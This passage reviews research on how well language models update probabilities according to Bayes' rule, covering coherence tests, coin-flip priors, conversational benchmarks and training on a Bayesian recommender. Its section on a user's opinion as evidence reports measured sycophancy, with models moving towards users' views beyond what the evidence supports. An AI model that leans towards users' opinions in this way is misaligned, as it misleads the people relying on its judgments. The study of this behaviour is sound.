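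Imran and colleagues suspect that the evidence strings are part of the reason, because they are much less probable than the answers. They found a lower slope in cases where the evidence was less probable. Some of the strings are about 30 words long, and small differences in probability compound over that length. If each of 30 tokens is 10% more probable after Austen than after Shakespeare, the whole string is about 17 times as probable (1.1³⁰), even if the difference is due to incidental wording. These incidental differences add random error to the expected updates, which flattens the fitted line because the expected updates are on the horizontal axis. If the errors varied as much as the true updates, even a perfect updater would have a slope of 0.5.

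Random error of this kind cannot fully explain why the larger models update too little. Even if it caused all the scatter around the line, the true slope would be the fitted slope divided by the square of the BCC. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, this is 0.457 ÷ 0.739² = 0.84. For the larger model in each of the other families, it is between 0.74 and 0.93, still below the slope of 1 expected from a Bayesian observer.

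The order of the text may also matter, because the likelihood comes from text that names the author before stating the preference, while the posterior comes from text in the reverse order. People who write in one order may have different tastes from people who write in the other, so a model that reproduced both kinds of text exactly could still violate Bayes' rule when a researcher combines probabilities from the two.

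One game in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* avoids long strings of evidence. A model repeatedly played against an opponent of one of two types, and the prompt included how often each type chose action A or B. If the first type plays A 28% of the time and the second 63%, seeing A should multiply the odds of the second type by 2.25. The researchers trained a linear classifier to predict the opponent's type from the model's activations and treated its output as the model's internal belief.

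In Llama 3.1 70B, the slope for these internal beliefs was close to 1 in the early rounds and then fell below 1. By round 10, the BCC was less than half its initial value. Improbable wording cannot explain this decline, since the evidence in every round was a single action. The early slope near 1 may come partly from the classifier, because its training rewarded accurate probabilities for the opponent's type.

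### Better updating or better associations

Bayes' rule can be rearranged as:

P(x | c) ÷ P(x) = P(c | x) ÷ P(c)

Both sides measure how strongly the evidence and the answer are associated. In the BCC test, coherence therefore means that mentioning Austen raises the probability of "social observers" by the same factor as mentioning social observers raises the probability of Austen. A model that had learned only which phrases tend to occur together could achieve this.

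A high BCC cannot rule out the view that language models are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns of words without any model of the world. A model that did only this, but had learned the statistics well, would also learn associations that work in both directions. This weakens the argument on Imran and colleagues' conference poster that their results are hard to reconcile with the stochastic parrot view.

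The BCC could also rise with size because larger models know more about authors. If a small model has barely learned that Austen wrote about society, both its expected and its observed updates will be mostly noise, and their correlation will be low. Learning more about Austen would raise the correlation even if the model updated in the same way. Imran and colleagues found that the BCC rose significantly with scores on four of six benchmarks, including the knowledge tests MMLU-Pro and GPQA. It did not rise significantly with scores on IFEval, which tests instruction following. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because the BCC also rose with scores on difficult mathematics problems. Testing models on invented authors, with their tastes described in the prompt, would help separate knowledge from updating.

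### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as forecasters

An earlier study, *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023), found little sign of improvement. For pairs of future events, A and B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 estimated the probability of A, of B, of A if B happens, and of B if A happens. By Bayes' rule, P(A | B) × P(B) must equal P(B | A) × P(A). The researchers measured a violation as the square root of the difference between the two products and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2.

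Suppose a model puts the probability of A at 0.5, of B at 0.4, and of A given B at 0.6. The last two multiply to 0.24, the probability of both A and B, so the probability of B given A should be 0.24 divided by 0.5, or 0.48. If the model answers 0.35 instead, multiplying that by the probability of A gives 0.175 rather than 0.24. The violation is the square root of the difference, about 0.25, which was the average for GPT-4.

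The table shows the share of strong violations on this check and three others. The negation check compares an event with its opposite, the paraphrasing check compares different wordings of one question, and the monotonicity check tests for impossible trends, such as a world record that gets worse.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrasing | 30.8% | 12.5% |
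| Monotonicity | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 was much more consistent on every check except Bayes' rule. On that check, it had 30 strong violations in 51 sets of questions, compared with 35 for the other model. The difference could easily be chance, but the sample is also too small to rule out a substantial improvement.

The wording of the prompt mattered at least as much as the model. When the researchers told GPT-3.5-turbo to restate each question in a standard form before answering, its rate of strong Bayes' rule violations fell to 45.1%, below GPT-4's rate with the original prompt. Improving one kind of coherence did not reliably improve another. Telling the models to consider each question together with its opposite reduced GPT-4's negation violations to 2.9%, but its Bayes' rule violations rose to 68.6%.

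### Correlation or error

Imran and colleagues discuss two explanations for why their result differs from that of Fluri and colleagues. One is the reversal curse, the finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". They reject this explanation because the reversal curse should have prevented a positive trend in their own data too. They think it more likely that Fluri and colleagues' measure penalises confident models.

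To support this, the researchers examined an error-based alternative to the BCC, the average squared difference between expected and observed updates. If a model gave every token the same probability, its expected and observed updates would both be zero. Its error would therefore be zero, and it would appear perfectly coherent while conveying no information. The researchers also flattened and sharpened the probabilities of real models by changing the temperature, and the BCC was more stable than the error.

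GPT-4's greater confidence does not fully explain its lack of visible improvement on Fluri and colleagues' check of Bayes' rule. A forecaster could pass that check by answering 50% to every question, so greater confidence could hide an improvement. But the same forecaster would also pass the negation and paraphrasing checks, so greater confidence should have made improvement harder to see there too. Violations on those checks still fell by more than half.

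The studies also differ in which models they tested and how they obtained probabilities. Fluri and colleagues tested models trained to follow instructions and asked them to reason in writing before stating probabilities for hypothetical events. Imran and colleagues used token probabilities from base models, with the evidence given in the text. Coherence could improve with size in one setting and not in the other.

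Fluri and colleagues' measure also misses large relative errors about rare events. If A and B each have a probability of 0.1, the probabilities of A given B and B given A should be equal, but a model could put them at 0.3 and 0.1. Multiplying each by 0.1 gives 0.03 and 0.01, so the violation is 0.14, which does not count as strong.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) proposes a measure of consistency that allows for noise in the forecasts. The measure treats a forecast as the frequency of an event in n trials, which has a variance of p(1 − p)/n when the true probability is p. With n = 100, the standard deviation is 5 percentage points for an event with a probability of 50%, but only 1.4 points for one with a probability of 2%, so the same discrepancy counts for more when the event is rare. This helps distinguish real inconsistency from noise, though the result depends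 on how much noise the researcher chooses to allow.

### Base and instruction-tuned models

The BCC trend comes only from base models, and instruction tuning may change how models update. In the earlier martingale tests, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only instruction-tuned models, generally did worst. Falck and colleagues suggest that the tuning may have made them less Bayesian. They point especially to GPT-3 170B and GPT-3.5, which they consider similar apart from the tuning.

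The comparison is suggestive, but OpenAI has not published enough detail to show that tuning was the only important difference. GPT-3.5 is also an exception to the pattern, as the only model that did well in the main Gaussian test. Even there, its forecasts were overconfident. They had a variance of 0.71, while the source had a variance of 1, and a Bayesian observer that knows the source's variance cannot make a forecast narrower than the source.

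Zhang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison and found that the tuned versions of three models discounted old evidence more than the base versions did. Stronger discounting is not necessarily less Bayesian, because the source in these experiments changed. It would be a disadvantage with a stable source, but the researchers did not test one.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* compared how accurately base and tuned versions of Qwen3 8B and 14B inferred hidden facts about a game. Internal beliefs were usually more accurate than stated ones in both versions, so tuning does not seem to affect this general pattern. The comparison did not include the BCC, so it is still unknown whether tuning changes how coherently the models update their beliefs.

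### What "scale" refers to

The claim that consistency grows with scale combines several variables that usually increase together, and researchers have run anything close to a controlled test on only some of them.

| Variable | Closest to a controlled test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Pythia models trained on the same text | BCC rises from 0.505 to 0.681 |
| Training steps | Saved versions of four Pythia models | Upward trend in BCC, not statistically significant |
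| Variety and quality of the training text | None | Unknown |
| Benchmark score | None | BCC rises significantly with four of six scores |
| Release date | None | Mixed |
| Instruction tuning | Base and tuned versions of three models | Stronger discounting |

The evidence is strongest for parameter count. Besides the Pythia results, Falck and colleagues found that GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters failed the coin-flip tests even with short continuations, while the 170-billion version mostly passed. In Zhu and Griffiths' audit of stated probabilities, the larger Llama 2 model was also more coherent than the smaller one. But size does not improve every measure steadily. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* compared the accuracy of beliefs across three sizes of Qwen3. The 32-billion version was best on average, but the 8- and 14-billion versions each did better on some tasks.

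The trend over training steps is inconclusive rather than negative, because it rests on only four models. Every step also added about 2 million tokens, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of longer training from that of more text. Benchmark scores are even harder to interpret, because raising a model's score requires changing something else, such as its size or training, and that change might be what raises the BCC.

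Comparing models by release date mixes the effects of all the other variables. Filbry and colleagues tested five open models without reasoning, two from 2024 and three from 2026, with about 14 to 35 billion parameters. On the invented protein problems, the newer models often identified the most probable protein but gave it too much or too little probability, while the weaker models did no better than guessing. None of the five updated accurately on these problems or in an animal guessing game, where the researchers calculated the correct posterior from each model's own likelihoods. The newer models' best guesses had improved more than their probabilities.

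### Newer commercial models

Nobody appears to have published the original BCC test on a 2026 frontier model. The test requires the probability of every token in a given text, which companies generally do not provide for their most capable models. The nearest substitute is in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, which calculated the BCC of GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from the probabilities they stated for their opponent's type in 500 repeated games. In all three models, the BCC and the slope declined over the rounds, as they had in the open models.

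The decline was slower in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers take as a sign that more capable models update better. But these two models wrote out their reasoning before answering and GPT-5.4 mini did not, so reasoning could explain the difference.

In Potash's audit of stated probabilities, the average gap for Claude Opus 5.5 was about a third of that for Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model from the same company and generation. This agrees with the trend in base models, although Anthropic does not disclose the models' sizes or how else their training differed. The audit also covers only probabilities given for one fixed body of evidence, and a model could be coherent there but still update too little when new evidence arrives.

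## Are the errors in the starting beliefs or in the updates?

A model's forecast may be wrong because the model started from a bad prior or because it updated a good one incorrectly. If the model updates correctly, more data will correct a bad prior, unless that prior excludes the truth, but faulty updating can leave the forecast wrong however much data arrives.

Errors in the starting beliefs and errors in the updates can look the same at first. Suppose two observers forecast flips of a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. Observer A updates correctly but starts as if it had already seen 10 heads and 10 tails. Observer B starts by treating every bias as equally probable, but moves only 40% of the way from 50% to the correct forecast. The table shows their forecasts of heads when exactly 20% of the flips land heads.

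| Flips seen | Correct forecast | A: bad prior | B: bad update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 25% | 40% | 40% |
| 100 | 21% | 25% | 38% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 21% | 38% |

A and B are too close to tell apart after 10 flips but clearly different after 100. In the first row, A and the correct observer both start at 50%, so we can't tell from a model's first forecast how strongly it holds its prior.

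Some faulty updates produce the same forecasts as a bad prior, no matter how much data the observer sees. Suppose an observer starts with every possible bias of a coin equally probable but counts each flip as a third of a flip. After h heads in n flips, it will forecast heads with probability (1 + h/3) ÷ (2 + n/3). This equals (3 + h) ÷ (6 + n), the forecast of an observer that counts every flip fully but has a prior three times as strong. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026) makes the same point about people who revise their beliefs too little. That pattern alone does not show whether they overweight the prior or underweight the evidence. A researcher needs independent information about the prior to tell these apart.

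### Coin flips and a preference for heads

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* that the errors come mainly from priors. They tested Gemma-2-2B, Phi-2, Phi-3.5-mini, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and OLMoE-1B-7B, several of them in both base and instruction-tuned versions, and the Pythia family up to 12 billion parameters. They gave the models 50 differently worded openings, such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", and compared the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" as the next word. Every model favoured heads before seeing any flips, some strongly.

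The researchers then added a sentence such as "When I flip coins, they land on heads 20% of the time." This had little effect on the base models, which still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80% whatever the stated figure. The instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, especially when the figure was 0% or 100%, but they were still biased towards heads. Larger Pythia models did no better than smaller ones.

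Actual flips had more effect than the sentence. In Llama-3.1-8B, three flips in the prompt brought the forecast much closer to the coin's true bias, and more flips brought it closer still. A gap remained after 100 flips, but part of it was unavoidable, because even an ideal observer learning a 20% bias from 100 flips would be off by about 3 percentage points on average. Larger models were again no more accurate, and the largest Pythia model was mostly further off than the smaller ones.

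To examine the updates, Gupta and colleagues used 100 flips from a coin that landed heads 75% of the time for the first 50 flips and 25% of the time for the rest. They fitted a discounted filter much like the one Zhang, Yang and Wang used for dice, but applied the discount to the prior's counts as well. The last column of the table, calculated from the discount factor, gives the maximum combined weight of all past flips.

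| Model | Discount factor | Greatest total weight, in flips |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.91 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 0.31 | 1.4 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models broadly follow Bayes' rule with a slight discount, and that most deviations come from badly calibrated priors. Zhang, Yang and Wang drew a similar conclusion when they split the errors of discounted filters. The table does not support this conclusion well. With a discount factor of 0.47, a flip from three steps back gets only a tenth of the weight of the latest one, which is more than a slight discount. The discount also shrinks the weight of the prior, which after ten flips is 28% of its original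 value in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.05% in the instruction-tuned version. If the fitted filter is right, a preference for heads can explain errors in the first few flips, but later errors must come from the update.

Such strong discounting may have been appropriate because the coin changed. The researchers could have tested this by fitting sequences without a change, but they did not. They also found no link between how much attention a model gave to a stretch of flips and how good its estimate was.

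### Stated and learned priors

A sentence about a coin is evidence, and a Bayesian observer would weigh it by how often such sentences are true. Suppose an observer would otherwise forecast 70% heads, then reads that the coin lands heads 20% of the time. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the sentence is true, it should forecast 45%. A forecast of 60% or more would be justified only if such sentences were true at most 20% of the time. The base models therefore gave very little weight to a direct statement about the coin.

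When an experiment sets a prior by stating it, the model may not adopt that prior. Its answers will then differ from the correct posterior even if it updates perfectly, and the researcher will mistake an error in the prior for an error in the update.

Further training can make models overreact to a stated prior instead of underreacting. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six base models and their further-trained versions whether German texts were by a human or an AI, and told them what share of the texts came from an AI. Raising that share from 20% to 80% changes the prior odds from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16, so the log odds of the answer "AI" should rise by log 16, or 2.77, for every text. They rose by only 0.18 to 1.40 in the base models, but by 3.67 to 10.93 in five of the six further-trained models. In the sixth, the reasoning model OLMo 3 Think, they rose by 1.21.

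For a text that gives no clue either way, the correct answer goes from 20% to 80%. Assuming the shifts are centred on even odds, the least responsive base model went from 48% to 52%, and the most responsive further-trained model went from 0.4% to 99.6%. Part of this overreaction is general overconfidence, since the further-trained models also gave more extreme answers in response to differences between the texts. The size of the shift also depended on wording. When the sentence named the share of human texts first, the shift in the further-trained Gemma 3 4B fell from 10.65 to 5.61.

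### Beliefs over a conversation

The multi-turn BayesBench tracks a model's beliefs as evidence arrives one message at a time. Samanta and colleagues tested seven instruction-tuned models: Llama 3 with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion. The benchmark has three kinds of task. In the first, the model estimates a coin's bias. In the second, it infers which of four types a film viewer belongs to and predicts the viewer's rating of another film. In the third, it judges a social conflict or the urgency of a medical case from the messages of a simulated user, who may exaggerate or play down the facts.

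The first two tasks have exact Bayesian answers. In the coin task, the models are compared with an observer that starts by treating every bias as equally probable. The third task has no exact answer because nobody can calculate how probable an ordinary message is under each hypothesis, so the researchers compared the models' answers with Reddit users' verdicts or with urgency labels.

On the coin task, the forecasts usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, and larger ones frequently kept going towards 0% or 100% as the flips accumulated. Poor memory cannot explain these errors, because each question included the running totals of heads and tails. A bad prior is also unlikely to explain the larger models' overshoot. After 25 heads in 100 flips, the correct forecast is 25.5%, and a Bayesian observer would forecast something near zero only if its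 prior had nearly ruled out biases around 25%.

The overshoot may instead come from how the question was asked. The researchers prompted the model to "Predict the next flip" with a single letter, and took its forecast from the probabilities of the two letters. A model trained to give the answer most likely to be right should always choose tails in this example, even if it estimates that a quarter of the flips land heads. Its letter probabilities could therefore be extreme even if its belief is correct. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that these questions do not directly measure an internal belief.

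In one comparison, Qwen 2.5 3B's errors changed with how the coin flips were divided among messages. Its average error was 26.4 percentage points when each message contained one flip, 15.3 when each contained ten, and 18.2 when a single message contained all 100. The coin and the opening instructions were the same each time, so the prior cannot account for the differences. This result supports Samanta and colleagues, who call the agreement with Bayes' rule that Gupta and colleagues found "highly circumstantial".

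The film task separates belief about the viewer from the forecast based on that belief. The prompt stated how common each type of viewer was and gave each type's average ratings of 50 films, with the titles hidden. The table shows the distance from the exact answer over the conversation, measured as the percentage of probability that would have to move for the two distributions to match.

| Model | Viewer's type | Rating of the new film |
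|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |

The larger models were better at identifying the viewer's type and worse at forecasting the rating. This is a third kind of error. It arises after the update, when the model turns a belief into a prediction. Telling a model which type it had just inferred modestly improved some forecasts. The exact answer is hard to match here because it uses the full distribution of each type's ratings, and the models were given only averages. Overconfidence in a single rating would also raise the distances in the second column. If the most probable rating has a 40% chance, a model that puts all its probability on that rating gets a distance of 60.

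In the social task, the models read accounts of 100 conflicts from a Reddit forum and estimated the probability that the narrator was in the wrong. They gave lower probabilities when a simulated user told them the story in conversation than when they read the same facts without a user. The gap was widest in the early messages, which contained mostly background. In the largest models it shrank with more evidence, as it would for an observer that starts with a prior in the user's favour and then updates. In the smaller models it tended to persist, even though more evidence should have reduced it.

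### A user's opinion as evidence

Sycophancy is the tendency of models to agree with their users. Moving towards a user's opinion can be reasonable, because the opinion may be informative. *BASIL* tries to separate the reasonable part of the movement from the rest. The researchers asked models for the probability of an outcome with no opinion in the prompt, with an opinion attributed to a named third person, and with the same opinion attributed to the user. They measure sycophancy as how much further the probability shifts when the opinion is the user's than when it is the third person's.

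The questions concerned how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral and whether it was culturally acceptable. When the researchers asked for a probability directly, Claude Haiku 4.5 moved 0.07 further in log odds towards the user's opinion than towards a third person's. The difference was 0.08 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.16 for Llama 3.2 1B. Starting from 50%, these differences would raise the probability to about 52% for the first two models and 76% for the third. GPT-4o-mini moved by 0.32 towards a third person's opinion and by 0.40 towards the user's, so without the third-person comparison, the researchers would have attributed the whole 0.40 to sycophancy.

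The researchers also compared each stated posterior with the one implied by the model's own prior and likelihoods. For example, a model might give an outcome a prior of 50%, and give the evidence a probability of 60% if the outcome is true and 20% if it is not. The posterior should then be 75%, so an answer of 85% is an over-update of 10 percentage points. A bad prior cannot cause this kind of error, because the calculation uses whatever prior the model has.

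Even with no opinion in the prompt, the typical gap between the stated and required posteriors was 20 to 45 percentage points across the six models. Adding the user's opinion changed the gap by −3 to +6 points, so sycophancy explains little of the overall error in these updates. Some of the gap may be noise, because the required posterior combines three stated numbers and each can be inaccurate.

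The overall change in error is small because larger changes in opposite directions offset each other. Moving towards the user added 3 to 21 points of error where a model's posterior was already too high, and removed 9 to 36 points where it was too low. This pattern is mostly a mathematical consequence of including only cases in which the model moved towards the user. Still, it shows that a sycophantic model can appear to update well when its sycophancy happens to correct a posterior that would otherwise be too low.

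*BASIL* does not settle how much a user's opinion should count. Its required posterior is the same in all three conditions, which gives the opinion no weight, but the comparison with a third person treats the opinion as evidence. To calculate the right response, a researcher would also need the model's estimates of how likely the user is to hold this opinion if the outcome will occur and if it will not.

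Checks of this kind also fail when the stated probabilities are extreme. In one part of *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite, because the model had given the evidence zero probability under one hypothesis. Bayes' rule then requires a posterior of 100% whatever the prior, so it is impossible to tell from these answers whether the model used its prior.

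Opinions and claims should also count for more when the source is reliable. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, questions with numerical answers and then told them that a named news source had given a different number. The models were close to chance at adjusting their answers more for the more reliable sources, and a source's popularity influenced them about twice as much as its reliability. Newer and larger models were no better at this. The researchers compared sources on the same question, so differences in the prior are unlikely to explain the results, and the error lies in how the models weighed the evidence.

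*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports another updating error in Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview. The models tended to keep their earlier answers, yet gave far more weight to advice that contradicted those answers than to advice that agreed. A Bayesian observer would shift its log odds by the same amount in either direction for equally reliable advice, whatever its prior.

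### Measuring the prior before the update

The most direct approach is to measure a model's prior, present the evidence and see how much of the prior survives. In log odds, the comparison is:

posterior log odds = a × prior log odds + evidence

Bayes' rule requires a to equal 1. (This differs from the prior weight in a weighted average, which should fall as the evidence becomes more precise.)

In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) estimated a for nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with up to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the probabilities that each model gave to different answers to an arithmetic problem, before and after telling it that a tool or a user had produced a particular wrong answer. Their estimates of a ranged from 0.20 to 0.65. If a model with an a of 0.4 initially considers the right answer 20 times as probable as the wrong one, it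 responds to the evidence as if the ratio had been only 3.3.

The models discounted their priors more when the answer came from a tool (0.00 to 0.44) than when it came from a user (0.30 to 0.85). A value below 1 could be reasonable if an observer expects other sources to make the same mistakes it finds tempting, because a tempting wrong answer is then weaker evidence than an odd one. But this reason seems to apply less to a calculator than to a person, yet the values were lower for tools.

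*AutoDiscovery* (2025) contains a single example of the same error. GPT-4o gave a probability of 0.96 to the hypothesis that health strongly predicts lifespan. Its answer fell to 0.51 when the prompt included experimental evidence, but a separate Bayesian calculation that combined the prior with the evidence gave 0.74. In the base models that Imran and colleagues tested, the evidence instead had too little effect. Both errors are in the update, which counts against attributing most of the errors to the priors.

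Other methods estimate the prior and the update together, so their results depend on assumptions about one of them. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) repeatedly fed GPT-4's answers back to it as new data. If a Bayesian observer samples its answers from its posterior, this process eventually produces samples from its prior. The method assumes that the model updates correctly, so it cannot test whether the model does. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) fitted a formula with separate terms for the prior and for the model's knowledge of each source. Further training changed both terms in small networks, and changed the prior more slowly in larger ones. But a formula without a prior fitted the results slightly better, so it is risky to read the fitted term as a real prior.

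### A design that would settle the question

To separate the two errors, an experiment has to vary the prior and the evidence independently. In the earlier urn example, a green marble is three times as probable from urn A as from urn B. Suppose one model halves its prior log odds and another halves the log odds that the evidence adds. If the prior for A is 80%, a green marble should raise it to 92%. The first model would give 86% and the second 87%, so they are practically indistinguishable. If the prior is 20%, the correct answer is 43%, but the first model would give 60% and the second 30%.

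*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) used a similar design with hospital records, mainly testing Qwen3-8B. The model estimated the risk that a patient in intensive care would need a ventilator within 24 hours. With the model's previous estimate held fixed, strong signs of worsening breathing raised its new estimate by 45 percentage points, while equally strong signs of improvement lowered it by 26. With the patient's data held fixed, raising the supplied previous estimate from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26 points on average.

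Nobody can say whether a shift of 26 points is too large or too small, because the correct size depends on what the previous estimate added to the current data. The shift should have been zero if the previous estimate contained nothing beyond the current data, and the full 80 points if it was independent information and the current data were uninformative. Whatever the previous estimate contained, a higher prior should never lower the posterior, yet in about 30% of cases the new estimate fell at least once as the supplied estimate rose.

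Filbry and colleagues gave every model the same prior, then calculated the correct posterior for the experiments each model chose and used it as the standard. If the model adopted the prior it was given, errors such as Gemma's on the invented proteins must come from the update.

A decisive experiment would first check that condition by asking the model for its probability before showing it any evidence. Two known urns are better for this than a coin of unknown bias, because one number then fully describes the prior. The experimenter would then repeat the test with several priors and several amounts of evidence. With a prior of 20% and three green marbles, the correct answer is 87%. A model that gives its prior half the proper weight would answer 93%, and one that gives the evidence half the proper weight would answer 57%. No published study appears to have run this full design on a language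 model.

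## What training on Bayesian examples adds

Training on Bayesian examples can greatly improve a language model's guesses about what a user wants. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to imitate a Bayesian program that makes such guesses. The models' accuracy rose from barely above chance to between 68% and 76%, compared with 81% for the program. Ordinary training had therefore not fully taught these models to act as Bayesian observers, but they may have had some of the ability without using it.

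### The flight-recommendation task

The model acts as a booking assistant for a simulated user. In each of five rounds, it receives the departure time, duration, number of stops and price of three flights and recommends one. The user then says which flight they prefer, but not why. After every round, the researchers test the model on 100 new sets of flights without giving it feedback.

Each user has a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each feature, and a negative weight means the user prefers low values. A flight's score is the sum of its features, each scaled from 0 to 1 and multiplied by the user's weight for it. The user chooses the flight with the highest score. Excluding the user whose weights are all 0, there are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users, all equally common.

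The Bayesian program, called the Bayesian Assistant, starts by giving all 624 possible sets of preferences the same probability. A choice has a likelihood of 1 under the sets that would lead to it and 0 under all others, so each update eliminates the sets that don't fit the choice. The Assistant then averages the weights in the remaining sets and recommends the flight that scores highest under that average.

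Suppose only price and duration matter, so there are 24 possible users. The first flight has a price of 0.2 and a duration of 0.9, and the second has a price of 0.8 and a duration of 0.2. If the user picks the first, 12 of the 24 remain, with average weights of −0.29 for price and +0.54 for duration. The Assistant now favours cheap flights, and favours long ones even more, because its prior gives people who enjoy long flights the same probability as people who avoid them.

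The table shows accuracy before any special training. Random guessing would give 33%.

| Recommender | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
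| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

The human figures come from 720 people who played the assistant for 48 of the simulated users. The participants improved significantly over the rounds and finished ahead of the small models but behind three of the larger ones. When they had little evidence, they tended to use a simple rule, such as always picking the cheapest flight. The comparison with the models is rough because the participants' accuracy is for the flights in the five rounds, not the 100 additional sets.

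The models' low scores are partly due to their priors. Most real travellers want cheap flights, but many of the simulated users do not. When the researchers kept only simulated users whose preferences matched those of real people, Gemma 2 9B was right about 60% of the time. But a bad prior cannot explain why 30 rounds of feedback helped no more than five.

Gemma also had trouble using information about the user's preferences to choose a flight. Even with the Bayesian Assistant's own posterior in the prompt, it recommended the right flight only 38% of the time. Accuracy was 48% when Gemma instead rated the user's preferences itself and the best flight was calculated from those ratings. Its direct recommendations therefore understate how well it updated.

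### Learning from guesses or from answers

Qiu and colleagues compared training conversations from two teachers. In oracle teaching, the assistant knows the user's preferences and always recommends the flight the user will choose. In Bayesian teaching, the Bayesian Assistant makes the recommendations, and many are wrong, especially in early rounds. Each teacher supplied 6,240 conversations, ten per user. The models learned to predict the teacher's replies using the same next-token objective as in pretraining.

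| Model | Untrained | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% → 37% | 50% → 61% | 57% → 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% → 38% | 48% → 62% | 57% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% → 37% | 43% → 53% | 55% → 68% |

Each cell gives accuracy after the first and fifth rounds. Models trained on either teacher kept improving as evidence arrived, but they learned more from the teacher that was often wrong. Two of the researchers, van Steenkiste and Linzen, suggest in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (2026) that imitating educated guesses teaches a model to stay uncertain.

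The log-loss argument suggests a more specific reason. Suppose the evidence after two rounds makes the user 60% likely to choose the first flight, 25% the second and 15% the third. Over many such conversations, the oracle recommends the first flight 60% of the time and another flight 40%, for reasons that don't appear in the conversation. The Bayesian Assistant relies only on the evidence, so it recommends the same flight every time, normally the first. Unlimited data from the oracle would also lead a model to the right forecast, but with a few thousand conversations, the Assistant's guesses show more clearly what the evidence implies.

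Experiments with Gemma ruled out two other explanations. The first was that wrong answers help simply by preventing the model from memorising its training data. When the oracle recommended a random wrong flight 40% of the time, final accuracy was only 45%. The second was that the Assistant needed the right prior. Gemma reached 71% when the Assistant started from Gemma's own prior and 66% when it started from the opposite prior, both above the 61% from oracle teaching.

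The trained models still fell short of Bayesian updating. Some choices, such as one between two flights that differ only in price, reveal more about a person's preferences than others. Untrained Gemma did no better after more informative choices, but the Bayesian-taught version did. When choices were very informative, however, its beliefs no longer improved at the same rate as the Assistant's.

### Transfer to hotels and shopping

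The researchers then tested the models on two tasks that were not in the training data. One replaced flights with hotels, which differed in price, rating, amenities and distance from the centre. The other used real products with long descriptions from an online shop, and its users wanted items such as a machine-washable shirt in size XL. The table shows accuracy after five rounds.

| Task and model | Untrained | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching |
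|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, Gemma | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Hotels, Llama | 41% | 56% | 65% |
| Hotels, Qwen | 36% | 48% | 59% |
| Shopping, Gemma | 54% | 61% | 73% |
| Shopping, Llama | 59% | 63% | 70% |
| Shopping, Qwen | 43% | 66% | 69% |

Van Steenkiste and Linzen write that models can "internalize the core principles of Bayesian inference", but the hotel results suggest that the models learned something less general. Choosing hotels is almost the same mathematical problem as choosing flights, and the Bayesian Assistant scores 81% on both, yet the trained models score 9 or 10 points lower on hotels than on flights. A model that had learned the principles independently of the subject should have scored nearly the same on both.

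The shopping results are harder to interpret because that task has no exact Bayesian answer. The models made better use of feedback, but their posteriors may not have been accurate. Models trained directly on shopping conversations reached 81% to 84%. The two teachers also differed less here, and for Qwen the difference was not statistically significant. Some of the benefit may therefore come from practice with this type of conversation, which had five rounds and three options in every task.

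### What the trained models believe

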